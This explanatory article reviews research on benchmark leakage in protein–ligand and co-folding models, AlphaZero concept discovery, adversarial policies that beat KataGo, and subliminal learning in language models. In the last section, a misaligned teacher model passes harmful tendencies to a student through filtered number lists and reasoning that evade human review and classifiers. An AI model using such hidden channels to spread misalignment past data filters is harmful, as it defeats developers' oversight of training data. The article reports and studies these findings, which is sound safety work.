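To build *PDBbind CleanSplit*, the researchers removed 711 training complexes that were near-duplicates of a test complex or had almost the same ligand as one and a similar affinity. Many training complexes were also near-duplicates of one another. Using stricter conditions, they repeatedly deleted the complex with the most near-duplicates until no near-duplicates remained, which removed another 1,451 complexes.

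They wanted to retrain the best published models on CleanSplit, but most lacked public code, training instructions or available data. They retrained two, Pafnucy and GenScore, and also built their own model, GEMS. The table gives the root-mean-square error in pK units on CASF-2016.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.52 | 1.65 |
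| Pafnucy | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |

An error of 1.05 means that Pafnucy's predicted affinities were typically off by a factor of about 11. After retraining, the factor was about 30, and most of Pafnucy's lead over the lookup program had disappeared. GenScore lost much less and ended with an error of 1.36.

Part of the drop may come from the cleaning rule. Graber and colleagues kept a training complex that closely resembled a test complex if the two affinities differed by more than one unit, because models can learn from such exceptions. A model that copies the affinity of one of these remaining complexes will therefore be wrong by more than one unit, which could make CleanSplit harder than a test on completely new complexes.

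### Why GEMS held up

GEMS represents a protein and its bound ligand as a graph. Each ligand atom and each nearby amino acid in the protein is a node, and edges connect nodes within 5 ångströms of each other. The amino acid nodes also include numbers from language models trained on protein sequences, and another language model supplies a description of the ligand. The developers attribute GEMS's performance to the sparse graph, the knowledge from the language models and the more varied training data.

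There is good evidence that the choice of training data affects accuracy. About half the test complexes (144) had no near-duplicate in PDBbind even before cleaning. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.48 when trained on all of PDBbind and 1.37 when trained on the smaller CleanSplit. Graber and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates lead a network to lower its training loss by matching structures instead of learning what makes a ligand bind.

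They also claim that GEMS has a "genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions", because removing the protein made its predictions worse, but the contrast they rely on is small. Removing the protein raised the error by 0.26 units after training on CleanSplit and by 0.20 after training on the original data, where they attribute the model's performance to memorisation. The comparison with other models is also uneven. GEMS did much worse on CleanSplit at first, so its developers substantially changed its design, but they trained Pafnucy and GenScore without changing their designs.

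Before CleanSplit, *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) redivided PDBbind to keep similar proteins and ligands from appearing in both the training and test sets. It also retrained four scoring methods and built a new test set from complexes published since 2020.

### Changing the pocket under AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts a protein's structure and the ligand's pose together from the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. Researchers call this *co-folding*. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that 80.5% of AlphaFold 3's predicted poses on PoseBusters, a standard test, were within 2 ångströms of the measured pose.

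Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such models respond when the pocket changes. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They took the 11 amino acids closest to the ATP and replaced them in three ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place;
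- with phenylalanine, a bulky, water-repelling one that fills the pocket;
- with amino acids as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, still placed the ATP in its usual position after the first change. After the second, some predictions shifted, but all remained biased towards the old pocket, and several had physically impossible overlaps between atoms. The third change gave similar results.

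The researchers checked their expectations with a physical simulation, in which ATP had a 61% chance of being bound to the original protein, 42% with glycine in the pocket and 0% after either of the other changes. The glycine test is therefore weak evidence against the models, since ATP might really stay there, but the other two tests are much stronger evidence.

They then made the same three kinds of change to all 285 CASF-2016 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for the unaltered proteins. After the changes, 42% to 52% still put the ligand in its original pose.

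Masters and colleagues think the models' other inputs explain much of this. Most co-folding models also use an alignment of related protein sequences and structures. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects which proteins a search for related proteins finds, so most of the input stays the same. Three of the four models also kept a ligand in place in a MEK1 complex that none of them had trained on, so familiarity with CDK2 was not the only cause.

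One objection is that the models cannot output "this does not bind". They are trained on structures of molecules that do bind and must place the ligand somewhere, so the usual pocket may be a reasonable prediction. But that doesn't justify overlapping atoms, and because the models always produce a pose, a plausible one is poor evidence that a compound binds.

Moving the ligand can also be the wrong response. When the researchers added a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) to a glucose molecule, Chai-1 immediately moved the molecule out of its pocket. They counted this as the expected response, but in their simulation the altered glucose had an 81% chance of staying bound.

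### Accuracy and similarity to known complexes

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, studied the effect of similarity with a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. It has 2,600 complexes published after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. For each one, they searched the older structures for the closest match, using

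similarity = overlap of the two ligand poses × share of the pocket that matches

on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap counts both volume and chemical features. If two ligands overlap by 0.9 but only half the pocket matches, the similarity is 45.

All four models were more accurate on ligands more similar to the training data. For the 90 ligands with similarity scores below 20, AlphaFold 3 got about 29% right, according to *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026). Although the test set was separated from the training data by date, about 75% of its ligands scored above 50, as did 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters.

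To check whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional docking program, which uses an approximate physical formula to fit a ligand into a given protein structure. When they gave it the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, it did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket, so their difficulty seems to be with new poses in familiar pockets.

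The researchers also tried copying from the most similar older complex. They built a model of the new protein from it and placed the new ligand where the old one had been. For familiar complexes, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 when scored only on the ligand's position. The comparison favors copying, because the researchers chose the older complex by comparing it with the correct answer.

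Lower accuracy on unfamiliar complexes does not prove that a model is copying old poses. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) points out that Runs N' Poses compares the training data with the true pose, not with the model's predicted poses. The paper proposes scoring each predicted pose by its resemblance to the nearest training ligand, which would help distinguish copying from other mistakes.

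Models that predict affinity may also rely on familiarity with the protein's family. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that the accuracy of one co-folding model's affinity predictions depended on whether the protein's family was familiar, not on whether the ligand was. A split that separates only similar ligands would miss this. An input-removal test that deletes only the protein would miss it too, because a model that relies on the protein family would do worse without the protein and so seem to be using the fit between protein and ligand. A model trained on the protein alone is a useful second check.

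### Newer models

Boltz-2 trained on structures up to June 2023, over 25,000 more than were available to Boltz-1. The added structures moved more of the test complexes into the familiar groups, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement on unfamiliar ones.

Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, acknowledges that AlphaFold 3 can struggle with unfamiliar complexes. It claims that its newer system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses. None of the other models that *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* tested on that group beat AlphaFold 3's 29%. Scientific American reports that the company published a 27-page technical report on IsoDDE in February 2026 but is keeping the model private, so outside scientists can only guess how it works. They also cannot run the altered-pocket test on it.

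### When resemblance is useful

Many drug projects involve well-studied proteins. A team may have dozens of structures of its target with related ligands and want to know how the next variant will bind. A model that relies on the variant's resemblance to those ligands is using relevant evidence, much as a chemist would. Runs N' Poses includes a group of 171 structures of one coronavirus protein and another of 136 complexes of protein kinases, a large family of drug targets. Škrinjar and colleagues call accuracy on such series an important goal.

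Results for the viral protein Mac1 support this use. In a review of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, a referee concludes that co-folding predicted the poses and affinities of known ligands better than docking did, but that docking was better at choosing which untested compounds to pursue. The co-folding models also failed to predict rare changes in the protein's shape.

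Even chemically similar molecules can bind to a protein with very different strengths. Chen and colleagues describe two similar ligands of a blood-clotting protein, one of which binds about 140 times more tightly than the other. None of the three programs they tested could distinguish them. Copying the answer from the most similar training molecule would fail here too, but the failure would barely affect the score on a test set with few such pairs.

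The best split depends on what a team plans to do with the model:

| Intended use | Closest test |
|---|---|
| More variants of compounds already measured | Random split |
| Compounds the same project will make next | Split by date within the project |
| A new type of compound for a known protein | Split by ligand similarity or binding mode |
| A new kind of protein | Split by protein family or shape |
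| A new compound and a new protein together | Split that keeps both apart |

*DEEPScreen* defends the random split as a good indicator of how well a model will find new binders that resemble the training compounds. Other splits can draw their training and test compounds from a single project. For example, *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* describes 1,162 inhibitors of one protein from a former project at the drug company Roche, and researchers have divided these inhibitors both by year and by how the ligand binds.

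An average over a mixed test set can hide the result that matters to a team. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page lists a version of the benchmark with 2,073 complexes, 76 of them in the least familiar group. If a model doubled AlphaFold 3's 29% in that group and matched it everywhere else, its overall score would be only about one percentage point higher.

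## What chess and Go programs know that players do not

Chess and Go lack many of the problems of hospital and laboratory data. The rules never change, nobody has to judge which label is right, and developers can measure success by counting wins. The opponent is the main thing that can change.

### Learning without human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without studying any human games. KataGo, a leading Go program with public code, learned in much the same way. Each has a neural network with two main outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each possible move, and the *value* predicts who will win. Training repeats three steps, known as *self-play*:

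1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, spending most effort on the lines that the network rates highly.
2. It adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search preferred.
3. It adjusts the value towards the actual result of the game.

In AlphaZero, the loss for one position is essentially

L = (y − u)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where y is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), u is the predicted result, p(a) is the policy's probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of the search spent on that move. Searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network always has something better to imitate.

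Nobody tells AlphaZero to protect its king or control the centre, but McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns that emerge in the network's internal activity during training.

### Extracting new chess concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. A layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, z. The concept's direction is another list of the same length, v, and the dot product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present.

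They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and a worse line that it rejected. They then solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

where z_t⁺ comes from the chosen line and z_t⁻ from the rejected one. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. A working version also needs a minimum difference between the two sides, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy every condition.

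Suppose a layer has only three numbers, and at some step they are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The concept (0, 1, 0) scores 5 in the chosen line and 3 in the rejected one, so it meets the condition, while (0, 0, 1) scores 1 and 4 and fails. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also used rejected lines that branched off later in the plan, which left fewer concepts that met the condition by chance.

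The researchers focused on two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games. In one of them, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw positions varied in about the same number of directions (728 and 730), so the difference arose inside the network.

### Filtering for concepts worth teaching

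Many of the candidate concepts were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first checked whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher on the best move in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the teacher on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

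Students learned the concepts faster from positions that illustrated them than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned may have been general chess skill. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers calculated the main directions of activity, u_i, separately for human games and AlphaZero's games. They then measured how well a combination of k directions from each set could reproduce the concept:

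novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ β_i u_i^human‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γ_i u_i^AlphaZero‖²

A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reproduce the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

This is a limited test of whether players know an idea. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have an advantage. A player may also know an idea that rarely appears in grandmaster games.

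### Testing four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

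| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a poor trade by the usual count (9 points for 6), and still come out better. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not this way of combining them.

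Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but a total gain of 11 puzzles with this split implies a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. An error that large would weaken the evidence, though the gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone.

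The study also had no control group. Like the people trained to read retinal images, every grandmaster was taught, so it is unclear how much they would have improved just by practising. They may have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, because random assignment does little to balance difficulty with only four puzzles per concept. A better experiment would show other grandmasters equally surprising AlphaZero moves from different concepts, then give everyone the same final puzzles.

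Even if the players learned the concepts, nobody could say exactly what those concepts were. The researchers describe the one behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but warn that their description may be incomplete.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs are far stronger than any human professional, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat one of them, KataGo, almost every time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

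The researchers trained this attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not look at its parameters. Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. When they added a simple rule about passing to KataGo, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

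The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and that confidence often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem. The table gives the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

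| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs.

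Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including one in which he gave it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero, another strong program, and other people later used the method against several more programs. Anyone who knows Go can see the ring and learn to defend it, unlike small adversarial changes to images, which are usually invisible to people.

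### Why self-play hid the fault

In self-play, the same network plays both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to try to capture one, so few games include the captures that would correct the mistake.

Such a fault has little effect on average strength. Suppose one self-play game in 10,000 depends on a ring, and the program misjudges the ring every time. Fixing the fault could change the result of at most 0.01% of games, too few for developers to notice in an ordinary comparison of strength. But an opponent that builds towards a ring in every game makes the program lose regularly.

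Under idealised conditions, some forms of self-play approach a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training covers only a small part of the possible games, and Wang and colleagues' results show that KataGo was far from that ideal.

KataGo's developer suggested another cause, which is that the program may have learned a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large groups. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. *ResTNet* (2024) similarly argues that recognising these rings requires information from the whole board, and proposes adding transformer layers, which can connect distant points directly.

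Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when given enough search. A new version of the attacker still beat it in 78% of games. They conclude that convolution isn't the cause and that self-play is a likely cause. They don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning, or the possibility that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

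### Training against the attack

KataGo's developer began training the program on ring positions in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training, it won again with slightly different rings.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. By the end, the defender could beat all the earlier attackers but could not reliably beat the last one.

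The table gives results for new attackers against each defence. The 47% comes from Wang and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board* reports the 27%.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
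| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates show that each defence left a weakness which an attacker could find with enough training. They don't rank the defences, because some attackers trained more than others. Almost all the successful attackers used rings. The exception won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits, by getting it to give away two stones in positions where the rules then stopped it from recapturing.

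The defences still made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker against the program from the nine rounds, using less than 5% of that program's training compute. The attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. These tests ended in 2024 and don't cover the KataGo networks trained since.

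### Will stronger models use more human concepts?

AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without training on human games, while KataGo failed to learn a Go concept that amateurs pick up easily. Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect as models become more capable.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, predicts that many different learning systems will arrive at the same concepts. An abstraction is a summary f(X) of some complicated thing X that keeps what is needed to predict things elsewhere, Y:

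P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is nearly all anyone needs to predict what the rest of the machine will do. If the world determines which summaries like this work, people and machines should both find them. In a strong version of this hypothesis, there is one natural set of concepts. In a weaker version, there are several useful sets, but few enough that a model is likely to learn concepts corresponding to ours.

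Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally, has conjectured that as models become more capable, they get harder to understand, then easier, and then may get harder again. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts fully. Models near human level are clearer because they can represent concepts like ours. Beyond that, models may develop better concepts that people find alien. A very strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict that, at least in some fields, this last stage doesn't happen, because human concepts would already be close to the best available.

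McGrath and colleagues' results support the hypothesis and the rise in Olah's curve, as does the discovery of the same features in image networks with different designs. In CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text, one artificial neuron responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". But CLIP learned from text that people wrote, so AlphaZero is better evidence that a system can reach human concepts independently. A search for known human concepts, however, cannot reveal what else a network has learned.

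Some features look much less natural. One neuron in an image network responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. Supporters of the hypothesis can place this in the first dip of Olah's curve, where a network has too little room to represent each concept separately. Packing more features into a network than it has neurons is known as *superposition*. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it may also be a main cause of adversarial examples. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because people don't use them, even though different networks converge on them as it predicts.

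*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats KataGo's weakness as evidence against the hypothesis, but says that how much it matters depends on whether KataGo has almost the right concept, with one or two errors that more training could remove, or has endlessly many such errors. Later attempts at defence suggest the answer is in between. Training removed particular errors but didn't give the program a general understanding of rings, and most new attacks exploited the same gap.

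A defender of the hypothesis could explain KataGo's original failure well by saying that it had seen too few rings to need the concept. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing once they encounter it. This explanation is less convincing after nine rounds in which almost a fifth of the games were against attackers using rings. Those attackers may have shown KataGo too narrow a range of examples, but a person needs only a few to understand the danger.

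Schut and colleagues' study offers some support for a second fall. AlphaZero's plans surprised world champions, who described some of the moves as "not natural". But if the players really learned the ideas behind them, then people can learn such ideas even when they are unfamiliar. The study cannot show how common these ideas are, because the researchers selected concepts that were new and teachable.

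A model's intelligibility can also vary from concept to concept, though Olah's curve treats it as a property of the whole model. Go professionals use KataGo to analyse their games, even though it has misjudged rings of stones that an amateur could defend.

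## Language models that learn traits from lists of numbers

A student network learned chess concepts from AlphaZero by imitating its moves. Language models often learn from one another in a similar way, and they can pick up a trait from text with no visible connection to that trait.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or numbers. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text. They may then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

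In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate examples produced by a teacher model. Developers use this to build cheaper models. The student can train on the teacher's text alone, or on the probabilities the teacher gave every possible next token. The probabilities contain much more information. For example, they can show that "3" was almost as likely when the teacher wrote "7".

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher model's examples can pass an unwanted habit on to a student model even after developers delete the ones that show the habit. *Nature* published the research in April 2026.

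### Passing on a love of owls

The main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers told a language model that it loved owls. They put this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They deleted every answer that broke a strict format, so that only lists of numbers remained.
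4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction about owls. This was the student.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

The researchers repeated this with other animals and with trees. Students of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). To check whether training on any numbers would have the same effect, the researchers also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. These students gave the same answer only 12% of the time. The trait also passed to students when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

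The researchers then tried a *misaligned* teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers its developers don't want. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still became misaligned. In another experiment, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was harmless and reached the right answer. The student trained on this reasoning also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but students of aligned teachers did not.

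### Different models and different ways of reading

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed some hint about owls. They read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to classify the examples, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. Neither method worked reliably, even though training on the lists changed a model's preferences.

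The effect also depended on the student model. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller OpenAI model, passed the trait to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. If the lists had contained a faint association that any model could learn, such as more nines because a cat has nine lives, the Qwen student should have picked up the trait too. The non-robust features in photographs, by contrast, often transfer between separately trained networks.

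GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, since each could pass traits to the other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had two hidden layers and 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three that had no assigned meaning.

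The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using its ten digit outputs. Training didn't target its three extra outputs, but they changed anyway because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started with the parameters the teacher had before training. It trained only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

The researchers then showed the student real digits and read its ten outputs for digits, which had never been trained. The student was right 55% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

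### A theorem about one training step

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this result. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step to match the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on.

The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between the two outputs. Call the shared starting parameters θ₀, and let Δ_T be the small change that training made to the teacher. Let J be the table of slopes at θ₀, which gives the effect of each parameter on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. One step with learning rate η changes the student's parameters by

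Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It doesn't move at all if J Δ_T is zero, which means the teacher's training left the observed outputs unchanged.

Now suppose that the teacher's change was itself one small step to reduce some loss L, so Δ_T = −ε ∇L(θ₀) for a small ε. The student's step changes that loss by about

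∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(η/ε) ‖J Δ_T‖² ≤ 0

The student therefore gets slightly better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, without seeing any examples of it.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two parameters, a and b, both set to 0. The model's main output is 2a + b and its extra output is a − 3b. Training raises the teacher's a to 0.2 and its b to 0.1, so its main output rises to 0.5 and its extra output falls to −0.1. The student then takes one step, with a learning rate of 0.1, to match the teacher's extra output. This changes the student's a to −0.01 and its b to 0.03. Its main output rises by 0.01, although it was trained only to lower its extra output.

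Suppose another student has the same extra output, but its main output is 2a − b. The same step lowers its main output by 0.05. In a real network, the slopes depend on the current parameters, so a student that starts from different parameters has different slopes and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem proves that a shared start is enough for transfer under certain conditions, but not that transfer is impossible without one.

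*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof covers only a first step near the shared starting point, whereas real distillation takes many steps and the teacher may have moved far from that point. Kitkana and Arora therefore followed the digit student through its whole training. At 78% of the steps, the direction that improved the match with the teacher also improved digit recognition. However, this direction was only very weakly aligned with the one that would most improve digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

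To find out whether this weak agreement mattered, they removed it from each step. If g is the direction for matching the teacher and t is the direction for recognising digits, they replaced g with

g − (g · t / ‖t‖²) t

whenever g · t was positive. The student matched the extra outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The small overlaps had therefore added up to nearly everything it learned about digits. Developers can't easily use this as a defence, because calculating t requires examples of the trait they want to block.

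*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of the digit experiment. It shows that the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass through them. It also explains that noise works better than real pictures because real pictures tend to activate fewer of the network's internal features.

### The dispute over LoRA

*LoRA* is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Instead of changing a large table of parameters W₀, it leaves the table alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

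W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

Here α sets the size of the change, and the *rank* r is the width of the thin tables. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts only 65,536.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 at different LoRA ranks. Traits transferred weakly at very low ranks, more strongly at middle ranks and weakly again at high ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The transfer disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model instead of using LoRA.

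Whether a student showed the trait also depended on the system prompt. One student was fine-tuned on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using a prompt that names the model as Qwen. With the same prompt in the test, 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal contained "wolf", compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. With an empty prompt, only 12.9% did. Applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. A test that uses the wrong prompt could therefore miss a trait the student has learned.

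Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small open model, instead of using LoRA, and the preference still passed to the student. This contradicts the claim that the effect in language models is only a by-product of LoRA. Kitkana and Arora's digit network was not trained with LoRA either.

Full fine-tuning may still fail in Qwen with the settings that Nief and colleagues tried. Qwen2.5 has about 7 billion parameters, compared with 160 million in Pythia, and a larger model might behave differently. Full fine-tuning can also need a different learning rate and more examples than LoRA, so the effect might have appeared with other settings.

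Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the *optimiser*, the rule that turns slopes into parameter changes. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each parameter. Plain gradient descent failed in their experiments. Tang and colleagues got plain gradient descent to work with a much higher learning rate, and they report that Nief's team and another group did too. An unsuitable learning rate is therefore a more likely cause of the failure than the optimiser itself.

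### What carries the trait

Researchers disagree about what in the lists carries the trait. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the trait still transfers without the entangled tokens. They traced most of the signal to a small number of *divergence tokens*, places where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. The effect disappeared when they left these tokens out of training.

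Blank and colleagues instead studied the models' internal activity. They instructed a model to love an animal, measured the average change in its activity, and called this change the teacher's *steering vector*. Adding the vector to an ordinary model makes it behave much as if it had received the instruction. Fine-tuning on the teacher's lists gave students a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote its lists, almost none of the preference passed to the students. Removing a student's own vector took away more than half of its new behaviour.

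The effect of adding the vector also helps predict which preferences students will learn. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the model prefer the animal, and students did not learn the preference from lists of numbers either.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The student's preference for the animal grew 1.9 times as much with the noise in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Meta's Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened the effect if the lists depended on meaningful associations. They suggest that each model has accidental connections between animals and numbers, and that a student with the same connections can recover the animal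 from the numbers. The noise could also have made students easier to change, and Hadley and Gultepe don't claim that accidental connections are the whole cause.

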